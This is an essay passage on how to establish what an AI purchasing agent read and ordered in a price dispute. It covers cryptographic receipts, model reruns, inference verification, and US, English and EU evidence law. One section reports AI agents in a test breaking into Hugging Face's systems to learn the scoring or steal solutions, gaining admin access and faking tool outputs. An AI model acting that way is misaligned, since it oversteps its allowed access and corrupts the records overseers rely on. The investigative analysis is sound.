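Farley's Acta draft also puts the signer in a proxy, but its main receipt records whether the agent had permission to use a tool. The receipt can include a hash of the rules in force. Suppose an employee raised the agent's spending limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros and later says the old limit applied. The hash in the receipt will match only the new rules, and the employee can't change the hash without the proxy's key.

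These receipts contain little about the price. The draft forbids raw tool arguments in a receipt and makes a hash of the tool's output optional. Farley also warns that an "allow" receipt shows that the call was permitted, not that the tool ran or what it returned. To show those things, the proxy has to issue a second receipt after the call.

In all three systems, the operator can access the key and replace the program that uses it. A dishonest operator can therefore make a false receipt that passes every check. A receipt signed by the called service would prevent this. The operator can still commit to its receipts early, as with any other log. Farley's draft mentions a proof of concept that submits receipts to the public log Rekor to prevent backdating.

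### When the operator is honest but doubted

Most disputes over a wrong order probably start with a mistake rather than an elaborate fraud. A price table contains an error, or a model misreads a number, and each side suspects the other of altering its records. An operator that committed to its log early has a good answer to that suspicion. If its log shows a price of 12.40 and a witness received the log's hash at noon on 1 October, the supplier can no longer claim that the operator changed the price after seeing the invoice. The supplier would have to argue that the operator's software recorded a false price within minutes of the call, three weeks before anyone complained.

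This protection takes little time, storage or money. In tests on synthetic agent activity, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their recorder added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Using measurements from a blockchain test network, they estimated that committing to 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30. An agent with 1,000 events a day would need half a megabyte of storage a day, and $2.30 would cover its commitments for 100 days.

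But at that rate a batch takes about two and a half hours to fill, and the operator can rewrite it until then. A single commitment costs about a quarter of a cent, so the operator could easily afford an extra one before each order. Notarising the price query instead would add around a second of delay and require a notary to be online.

The operator also doesn't need the provider's help. It can log calls to every tool, including programs on its own machine, and can add details no provider sees, such as the hash of the model input or a manager's approval. These records are useful even without a dispute. Kuan told Help Net Security that vendors adopt his package because "it closes deals" with customers who would otherwise have to trust the vendor's description of its own agent. He added that it's early and most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

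To benefit, the operator has to keep the supplier's reply as well as the log. Kuan's package stores only hashes and redacted summaries of the values it records. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase old contents for privacy while leaving the chain intact. If the operator erased the reply before 22 October and kept only its hash, the log would show that a reply arrived at 11:58, but the operator couldn't show the judge the price in it.

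## Testing the operator's account against other evidence

Suppose the operator's log contains a copy of the reply with a price of 12.40, but the supplier says its server sent 21.40. Neither side signed anything, and nobody independent of the operator stored a hash of the log. An investigator can still compare the log with records the operator didn't write.

### Records that other people hold

The supplier has had the order since 11:58 on 1 October. If the order is for 400 units at 12.40, the operator can't have made up that price after the invoice arrived. If the supplier's system rejects orders whose price doesn't match the current price table, and it accepted this one, the table probably contained 12.40 at that moment. Otherwise, the order shows only what the agent wrote, which would be the same if the server had sent 21.40 and the model had misread it.

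The supplier's server logs may not help much, because web server logs typically record the time, address and length of each reply but not its contents, and the reply has the same length with either price. The history of the price table is better evidence. If it shows 21.40 since September, and a hosting company's backup from before the dispute shows the same price, a typing error in the table is unlikely. If the supplier's own records show 12.40, the investigator can believe them, because the supplier had no reason to invent an entry that costs it 3,600 euros.

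The companies that carried the connection saw only encrypted data, so they can confirm its time and approximate size but not the price. A payment company knows the amount, but the investigator should ask who set it. If the supplier's system charged the operator's card 4,960 euros, the supplier was asking for 12.40 per unit. If the operator's software entered the amount, the payment only repeats the order. Here the supplier sent an invoice three weeks later, so there may be no payment record.

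Web archives such as the Wayback Machine keep dated copies of public pages. A copy of the supplier's price list from that morning could reveal a mistaken price. But an archive is unlikely to have the API's reply, because getting it requires a customer's key. The archived price list may also come from the wrong hour or show a price that this customer doesn't pay.

Other customers' results can rule out some explanations. Suppose 30 customers asked for the price of 400 units around noon and all logged a reply of 21.40. Their logs are unsigned too, but 30 unrelated companies are unlikely to have invented the same price. If they all use the same price table as the operator, a typing error in the table would have affected them too. One machine with an old copy of the table could still have sent 12.40 to the operator. If that machine answered one request in ten, the chance that none of the 30 customers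 reached it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

### Running the model again

None of these records shows what input the model received. An investigator can test this by giving the same model two versions of the input, one with the operator's price and one with the supplier's, and comparing how likely the model is to produce the recorded order from each.

A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For an output with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the log-likelihood ratio is

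LLR = Σ [ln p(*y*ᵢ | operator's input, earlier tokens) − ln p(*y*ᵢ | supplier's input, earlier tokens)]

A positive result favours the operator's version. With made-up probabilities, the calculation could look like this:

| Token in the order | Probability if the input has 12.40 | Probability if the input has 21.40 | Difference in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| order | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
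| 400 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 6.19 |
| .40 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The sum is 6.21, nearly all of it from one token, so the order is about 500 times as probable if the model read 12.40.

A factor of 500 does not settle the matter, because a wrong price from the server is also rare. If the server sends 12.40 instead of 21.40 once in 10,000 replies, a misreading by the model is still about 20 times as likely as a wrong reply. If the server does so once in 100 replies, the operator's version is about five times as likely as the supplier's. The investigator therefore needs to estimate the server's error rate, and could do so from other customers' results.

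The investigator also depends on the operator for a record of the rest of the input. Suppose the real input included the instruction "we have agreed 12.40 with this supplier" and the operator deleted that line from its log. The model might have ordered at 12.40 because of that instruction, even after reading a reply of 21.40, and the test would wrongly support the operator's account.

An operator that fakes the input can also generate a matching output. It can put 12.40 into an invented reply, run the model on it and save the output. A rerun will then match the log, because the model did write that text after reading that input. The test works only on output that someone else recorded at the time, such as the order in the supplier's system.

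This causes a problem with models that reason before they act. If the operator's log contains the sentence "the quoted price is 12.40", the model would probably order at 12.40 after that sentence, whichever price the input contained. Only the operator has a record of the sentence. The investigator should therefore run the model many times on each version of the input, with new reasoning each time, and count the orders at 12.40. If 990 of 1,000 runs with the operator's input lead to an order at that price, compared with 2 of 1,000 with the supplier's input, the ratio is again about 500.

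Even a correct result shows only what the model read. An operator that replaced 21.40 with 12.40 before the model saw the reply would pass the test.

### Numerical noise and altered inputs

Repeating a run exactly is difficult. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times with random sampling turned off.

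*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) allows for this noise by having the model host save a fingerprint during the run. Every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, compressed to 258 bytes. A verifier later feeds the input and output through the model in a single pass and compares the values. It rejects the run if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. Honest runs on different processors and software produced at most 28 such differences.

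Ong and colleagues also tested three altered prompts, which told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty, or always praise tacos. The altered runs produced at least 95, 74 and 67 differences, so the method caught all three changes. But Ong and colleagues expect minor changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect. Swapping two digits in a long data sheet is a smaller change than any they tested.

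A later proposal, *TensorCommitments* (2026), accepts that TOPLOC can often detect added instructions like these. But it objects that TOPLOC checks only one layer, so a dishonest host that controls the model's internal values could change the answer while staying within the error TOPLOC allows.

A fingerprint would help in the price dispute only if someone other than the operator had saved it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows that a model could have produced these internal values from this text, not that the model wrote the text. An operator that hosts its own model could compute a new fingerprint for a faked input. A separate model host could save fingerprints for its customers, but it could instead save a hash of the input, which would take only 32 bytes and reveal even a single changed digit.

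Karvonen and colleagues' own method uses the seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers. In the sampling method they study, the model picks the token *i* with the largest value of

ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature (which sets how random the output is), and *g*ᵢ is noise generated from the seed. A verifier with the same seed regenerates the same noise, and over 98 per cent of its choices match the recorded tokens. When they differ, the verifier measures how far the recorded token's value fell below that of its own choice.

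A seed could reveal whether a rare misreading happened. Suppose the model host kept both the seed and the output, and the investigator reruns the supplier's version with that seed. If the model had originally read 21.40 and written 12.40, it would probably make the same mistake again. If it copies 21.40 correctly, it probably never read 21.40 in the original run. Someone other than the operator must also have a record of the seed, because almost any substitute seed would make the model copy the price correctly.

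Karvonen and colleagues tested for compressed models, wrong temperatures, wrong seeds and sampling bugs, but not for altered prompts. They needed up to 300 tokens to detect a heavily compressed model reliably and thousands to detect subtler faults. An order might have only 30 tokens, but a changed price should strongly affect one of them. If the seed is unavailable, they recommend using the tokens' probabilities alone, as the log-likelihood ratio does. This method needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect faults such as compression, and a dishonest host can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

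These methods also require the model's weights. If the operator used a closed model, only the model host can run the test, so the judge has to trust the host.

Zhou proposes replaying recorded inputs as a regular audit. If an operator passes *n* random checks, an auditor who accepts an error probability of α can conclude that it departs from its declared model in at most 1 − α^(1/*n*) of its runs. With 100 checks and α = 5 per cent, the limit is about 3 per cent. Passing the audit is good evidence about the operator's general conduct but weak evidence about one disputed order, which could be among the 3 per cent.

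### When each side holds the other's commitments

The supplier and the operator could have made their logs much easier to compare by exchanging signed hashes as they went. PeerReview, a system that Andreas Haeberlen and colleagues published in 2007, does this for every message between computers that don't trust each other. Following the description in *CFT-Forensics* (2023), a price query would work like this:

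1. The operator logs its request and sends it with a signed hash that fixes its log up to that point.
2. The supplier logs a copy of the request and answers with a signed hash of its own log.
3. The supplier logs its reply, containing the price, and sends it with a new signed hash.
4. The operator logs a copy of the reply and acknowledges it with a signed hash.

If the supplier sent 12.40 and later presents a log with 21.40, that log won't match the hash the operator holds. The operator's acknowledgement also protects the supplier, because it commits the operator to the price it received. In a larger network, participants forward the hashes they receive to the signer's witnesses, who can notice if the signer keeps two versions of its log.

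According to *AUDITA* (2026), which extends these ideas to groups of AI agents, PeerReview guarantees that evidence of a detected fault irrefutably identifies the faulty participant, and that a participant that followed the rules can always refute a false accusation. *AUDITA* also describes a later system, CSAR, that logs a program's inputs and random choices so that these guarantees still hold for programs that use randomness. For a model, the log would include the random seed.

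Like any exchange of signatures between supplier and operator, PeerReview doesn't show what the model read unless the model host takes part as well.

Without signatures, an investigator can still compare the operator's log with the tool provider's line by line. If both show a single call at 11:58, the investigator can usually accept this, since the parties have opposing interests and neither would help the other lie. If the logs give different prices, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

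### Two sets of records in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations show what each company's records can contribute when neither set is complete.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's log of more than 17,000 events was enough to reconstruct a timeline and identify the affected credentials, but not to determine which model was acting. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

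Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used. The company concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to its account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's records also contained the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined that reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable, but the company had only a record of the agents' actions.

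METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board on which the agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise.

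At first, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI supplied a broader set. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that wrote them. They concluded that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

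An investigator could test the operator's log the same way, by checking whether it contains the requests that the supplier's server recorded. If the operator had deleted a tenth of the requests from its log, checking a random sample of 100 from the server's records would almost certainly reveal it. To be sure of finding a single deleted request, the investigator would have to check every request from that day.

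The messages on an earlier message board were lost on 6 July, before the intrusion, when OpenAI replaced the system that held them. Resets of the agents' machines had also removed parts of many transcripts. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The agents had also faked tool outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. A false tool result in an honest operator's log could therefore come from the agent. METR also thinks it unlikely but possible that agents changed the message board, because they had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July.

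This kind of investigation is far too expensive for a dispute over 3,600 euros. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free API credits, mostly because it needed AI agents to read the very long transcripts. METR still answered only limited questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

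### Asking the model what it was told

Asking the model what price it received would give the investigator no additional evidence. Answering a request doesn't change a model's weights, so without a stored record of the old conversation, any price it gives is a guess. If the investigator supplies the operator's log, the model will just repeat the 12.40 recorded there. The model host may still have the original conversation, and the investigator can then use that stored copy as evidence.

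In the Hugging Face case, the reviewers couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access, so they relied on what it had written during the events. Similarly, if the purchasing agent told the user at 11:58 that the supplier had quoted 12.40, and the user kept that message, the operator can't have invented the price later.

But models make mistakes when they report what they have read or done, as Maxwell's live runs and the research that Hu and colleagues cite showed. In the Hugging Face investigation, one of the AI agents that METR used for its analysis also described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

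A model's reasoning can also be sincere but wrong. Many agents in the Hugging Face case believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. They had inferred this from a paper about the test, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

The investigator could give the model several thousand replies with known prices and count how often it copies one incorrectly, instead of asking it about the disputed call. The error rate would help interpret a rerun, because it indicates how plausible it is that this model read 21.40 and wrote 12.40.

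## Who has to prove what when only the operator has records

A judge has to decide the price dispute even if the evidence is poor. The supplier wants 8,560 euros, the operator thinks it owes 4,960, and one of them has to bear the difference of 3,600. If the judge is still undecided about a fact after tests of the operator's log, the party with the burden of proof loses on that fact. In a civil case, proving a fact means showing that it is more likely than not.

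The House of Lords applied this rule in 1985 to the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm weather. Its owners, who were claiming on their insurance, blamed a collision with a submarine, while the insurers blamed the worn hull. The trial judge thought a submarine extremely improbable but found the insurers' explanation even less convincing, so he ruled for the owners. The House of Lords reversed his decision. A judge can hold that the party with the burden of proof has not proved its case, instead of choosing the better of two bad explanations.

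The burden of proof normally falls on whoever sues. If the operator has paid 4,960 euros and the supplier sues for the rest, the supplier has to prove a price of 21.40. If the supplier has already charged 8,560 euros to the operator's card and the operator sues to get 3,600 back, the operator has to prove a price of 12.40. If the evidence is inconclusive, the supplier loses the first case and the operator loses the second, so an operator with weak records has good reason to check invoices before paying them.

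### Getting a log admitted in the United States

American federal courts first decide whether a jury may see the log. A dispute over 3,600 euros would normally go to a state court, but many states have similar rules.

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the operator to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the operator says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the operator can do this by describing the system that made the log and showing that it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this provision confuses authenticity with reliability. The essay also cites a warning, in a memo for the committee that drafts the rules, that abolishing the provision could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

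Since 2017, the operator hasn't needed to bring an engineer to court to authenticate its records. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a record was generated by an electronic process that gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for a copy of electronic data, for which the person usually compares the copy's hash with the original's. The operator has to notify the supplier and let it inspect the record and the certificate.

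The operator's own engineer can sign both certificates. If an employee changed 21.40 to 12.40 on 22 October and the engineer copied the log on 23 October, the copy's hash would match the log's and the certificate for the copy would be correct.

The other side may also object that the log is hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. The supplier's quote isn't hearsay, because the court needs to know only whether the supplier made it. Many courts also hold that a fully automatic log entry isn't hearsay, since no person made a statement.

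If a court does treat the entry as hearsay, the operator can use the exception for business records in Rule 803(6). It has to show that:

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time;
- the business kept the record in the course of its regular activity;
- making such records was its regular practice.

The court must still exclude the record if the supplier shows that its source or the way the operator prepared it makes it untrustworthy. The supplier has this burden, so it would need a specific reason for doubt, such as a file modified on the day the invoice arrived.

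A log that the software writes for every call fits the business records exception well, but an account that an employee writes after receiving the invoice does not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a railway's interview with an engine driver after an accident was not a business record, because the railway's business was running trains and the interview mainly served litigation.

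### When the log is gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have preserved for litigation but lost because it did not take reasonable steps. If the other side can't obtain the information elsewhere and the loss harms its case, the court can order measures to repair that harm. The court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before it can presume that the lost records were unfavourable, tell the jury to presume this, or decide the case against that party.

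The duty to preserve records starts when a party should expect litigation. If the operator's software automatically deleted the log of 1 October after 14 days, the log was gone on 15 October, a week before the invoice arrived, and Rule 37(e) would probably not apply. If the operator deleted the log on 23 October, the day after the invoice arrived, the judge would have to find out why. Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to records that never existed, so an operator can't be sanctioned under it for losing model input it never stored.

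### Proposed American rules for AI evidence

A certificate under Rule 902(13) can show that a machine produced a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is sound. Proposed Rule 707 would require a party offering such a conclusion to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, as expert testimony must. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) worried that a party could otherwise avoid the reliability test for expert witnesses by offering an AI system's conclusion directly, or through someone who only operated the system.

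The version published for comment in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated" evidence of this kind. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice objected that this version could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts already routinely admit. In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added a requirement that the party normally provide an expert. It then decided to consult technology experts before seeking further comments.

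Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

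Even if adopted, Rule 707 would probably not cover a log entry reading "received 12.40", because a person reporting the same thing would be an ordinary witness, not an expert. The rule would apply if the operator asked a model to read the log and explain why the order went wrong, then offered the explanation as evidence without an expert witness. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. A judge could usefully ask the same questions about an ordinary log.

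The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The party relying on the item would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The supplier couldn't trigger this stricter test just by pointing out that anybody can edit a log, but it might be able to if its price history contradicted the operator's copy of the reply.

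Under the draft, the stricter test could apply to a false tool result with a price of 12.40 if the operator had a language model write it, but not if an employee typed it by hand. This is odd, because the forgery would be just as easy and just as hard to detect either way.

### The English presumption and the Horizon cases

In English criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required a party relying on a computer's document to show that there were no reasonable grounds to suspect improper use, and that the computer had worked properly or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission considered this requirement unhelpful and recommended its repeal in 1997.

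Since 2000, the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), an opponent can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the party relying on the evidence must then prove that the software worked. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* adds that courts also apply the presumption in civil cases, and objects that the evidence needed to rebut it is usually in the other party's system.

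The Post Office's Horizon system showed how much harm can result when only the operator has records. Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon, which kept the accounts of local post offices. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, gives a reported total of more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That increase should have raised doubts about the new software, but each defendant could point only to a shortfall in one branch.

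In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He held that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, that its successor still had a significant number of bugs, and that only the version introduced in 2017 was much more reliable. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert or change transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The records could therefore be wrong because of a fault or an edit, and an accused subpostmaster could not see either.

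The presumption was only one of the reasons for the convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024.

Reform of the presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence in January 2025 and suggested that any change should cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device only records, such as emails. A saved copy of the supplier's reply resembles an email, but the agent's statement of the supplier's price is generated by software. The operator could therefore face different rules for two parts of the same log, even though it could have edited both.

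In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption, but she withdrew the amendment after debate. Lord Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He also cited a letter in which she said that France requires parties to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that India requires them to authenticate it through a strict statutory process. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer's output under the new process without proper access to the system.

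Changing the procedural rules may not be enough. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for June include no agenda item on computer evidence, but they show that the committee agreed its rules couldn't determine the admissibility of expert evidence, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers also comes from the common law, so the committee may have equally little power over it. A different minister, Lord Stockwood, has promised to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, but the presumption remains for now.

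The government had argued against reform because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, so stricter rules could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron replied, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that evidence this common shouldn't remain "above the law". Both concerns are reasonable. Requiring an expert for every text message would waste a lot of time, but a court could ask for proof only when the party challenging the evidence gives a plausible reason for doubt and the other side controls the system.

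### European duties to keep and disclose logs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The companies that develop and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

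An agent that buys machine parts probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the operator in the price dispute could discard its log without breaking these rules. The Act also doesn't require companies to give an outside witness a hash of their logs, so they could still rewrite them.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers cases where a company withholds its records. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage.

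For example, an agent that controls a family's boiler might read a pressure limit from the manufacturer's server and then set the pressure too high, so that a pipe bursts and ruins the furniture. If the family sues the company that made the agent, the case could proceed like this:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as the plumber's report.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, including the agent's log. The court limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets.
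3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. The company can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

A company that kept no log has nothing to disclose, so a disclosure order alone may not help the family. But the court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's recitals give the example of a product without the logging functions the law requires. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the family shows that this is likely.

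The directive wouldn't help anyone in the price dispute. It provides for compensation only to natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Paying 3,600 euros too much is a purely financial loss, so the parties have to rely on contract law and national courts' ordinary disclosure rules.

### Agreeing in advance whose record counts

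The supplier and the operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing before the first order on what will count as evidence. Companies did this when they began to exchange orders electronically. The European Commission's 1994 model agreement for electronic data interchange makes records kept under it admissible and treats them as proof of the facts they contain unless someone produces contrary evidence. It also requires the parties to store their messages unaltered.

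Banks often go further and make their own certificate of the amount owed conclusive unless it contains an obvious error. A similar clause could base the price on the supplier's log. This would be cheap and predictable, but any typing error that wasn't obvious would bind the operator, and the supplier could alter the log in its own favor.

A fairer clause for the price dispute could read:

> If the order cites a reply that the supplier signed, the price is the one in that reply. If the supplier did not sign the reply, the price is the one in the accepted order. Either party may prove that a record is false.

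The second sentence matters most while few providers sign. It relies on a document that both sides have, so neither needs access to the other's system. The supplier can protect itself by having its software reject orders with the wrong price. The contract should also specify how long each side must keep its records and how soon it must object to an invoice.

Such clauses work less well against consumers. The European Union's directive on unfair contract terms lists terms that may be unfair, including those that unduly restrict the evidence available to a consumer or give the consumer a burden of proof that the law puts on the other party. A court might therefore refuse to enforce a clause that makes the operator's log conclusive against a private user.

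The Horizon litigation also shows the danger of treating silence as agreement. The Post Office argued that subpostmasters were bound by the branch accounts they had signed. In an earlier judgment of March 2019, Fraser rejected this argument for disputed shortfalls because the system had given subpostmasters no proper way to record disagreement.

### Should the burden fall on whoever could have secured proof?

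If the contract doesn't assign the burden of proof, a legislature or court could put it on the party that could have secured proof most easily. Similarly, when a customer denies having authorised a payment, European payment law requires the bank to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. The bank's record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

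The main argument for putting the burden of proof on operators is that it changes what companies do before a dispute. It can lead to more wrong decisions in the disputes themselves. Suppose the judge has only an unverified log in each of 100 disputes between users and operators, and the operator is right in 70. If users have the burden, they lose all 100 cases, 30 of them wrongly. If operators have it, they lose all 100, 70 of them wrongly.

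Moving the burden to the operators therefore makes the immediate results worse. But if it leads them to secure conclusive proof in 95 of the next 100 disputes, the burden of proof decides only the other five. With the same share of honest operators, the new rule would then produce about three or four wrong decisions, compared with 30 under the old rule.

Securing evidence can be cheap. If each outside commitment costs a quarter of a cent and one order in 10,000 is disputed, an operator would pay about $25 per dispute. But proving what the supplier sent costs more and may not be possible with every server.

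People who learn that an operator has no proof may also make false claims, which would reduce the 70 per cent in the example. An honest operator may lose a dispute because a disk failed. These risks would be harder for small operators to bear, and all operators would have a reason to store more of their users' conversations than is good for privacy.

A sensible rule would therefore depend on what was practical at the time. As long as hardly any providers sign their replies, a court shouldn't penalise an operator for lacking a signed one. It could more reasonably ask why the operator didn't keep the unsigned reply or give a hash of it to a witness.

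### The operator's log against the supplier

The log may be unnecessary in the price dispute because the order states a price of 12.40, and a court might hold that the supplier accepted this price by shipping the parts without objection. The log matters if, under the supplier's terms, the price quoted by its API overrides any price in the order.

If the supplier sues for the remaining 3,600 euros under those terms, it has to prove that its server quoted 21.40. It can offer the history of its price table, and the operator can respond with the saved reply. An American court would probably admit both as business records and let the jury decide how much weight to give them. In England, the supplier could invoke the presumption that its server worked properly, but the operator could invoke it for its own computer, so neither would gain much. The presumption also doesn't cover a claim that a person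 deliberately altered a record.

If the supplier has only a recent printout of the table, the judge may find the two accounts equally credible. The supplier then loses because it bears the burden of proof. If a hosting company's backup from September also shows 21.40, the supplier has probably met that burden, unless the operator can explain why the server might have sent something else. A hash stored with a witness at noon on 1 October would make the operator's answer much stronger.

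The rule about ease of proof doesn't clearly favour either company here. The supplier could have signed its reply and the operator could have committed to its log, but both chose not to, so a judge has no strong reason to depart from the usual burden of proof.

### The user against the operator

The user is in a weaker position because they saw neither the supplier's reply nor the model's input. Suppose the user told the agent to pay at most 13 euros per unit, then had to pay the supplier's full invoice and now sues the operator for 3,600 euros. The operator blames the supplier and produces a log in which the supplier quoted 12.40 euros.

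What the user has to prove depends first on the contract. If the operator promised that the agent would never commit the user to more than 13 euros per unit, the user needs only the instruction and the invoice to prove a breach, whatever the server sent. If the operator promised only reasonable care, the user has to show that the operator was careless, and most of the evidence is in the operator's systems.

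In *Evidence from computers*, Mason describes a similar case he argued in 2009 for a Mr Job, who denied making cash withdrawals of £2,100 from his account. Mason expected the bank to rely on the presumption that its systems worked. The judge agreed that courts should be wary of taking that presumption at face value, but a general caution about computer evidence doesn't show what went wrong in a particular transaction, and Job lost.

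The user should therefore ask for specific records: the complete log for that day, the saved reply, the model's input and any outside commitments. In larger English cases, the operator would normally have to disclose relevant documents even if they hurt its case. A claim of this size would usually go through the small claims procedure, where those rules don't apply, although the judge can still order the operator to produce particular documents. American courts generally offer wider access to documents, but small claims courts often limit it too.

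If the operator has no log, the result depends partly on whether it had a duty to keep one. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship's employee claimed that noise at work had damaged his hearing, but his employer had never measured the noise, although it had a duty to. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence unavailable risks having the facts found against it.

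The AI Act probably doesn't impose such a duty on the operator of a purchasing agent, but the contract could. English law may also impose one if the operator itself is legally the user's agent, with authority to make contracts on the user's behalf. Someone who handles another person's money in that role must keep proper accounts and produce them on request. An operator that spends thousands of euros for a user and can't say what price it was quoted would then have to explain the gap in its accounts.

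The case for moving the burden of proof is much stronger here than between the two companies, because the user could not have signed the reply, notarised the connection or kept the model's input. The operator could also bring the supplier into the case, so that one judge decides what the server sent. Otherwise, the operator could lose to the user because it can't prove that it received 12.40, then fail to recover the money from the supplier for the same reason.
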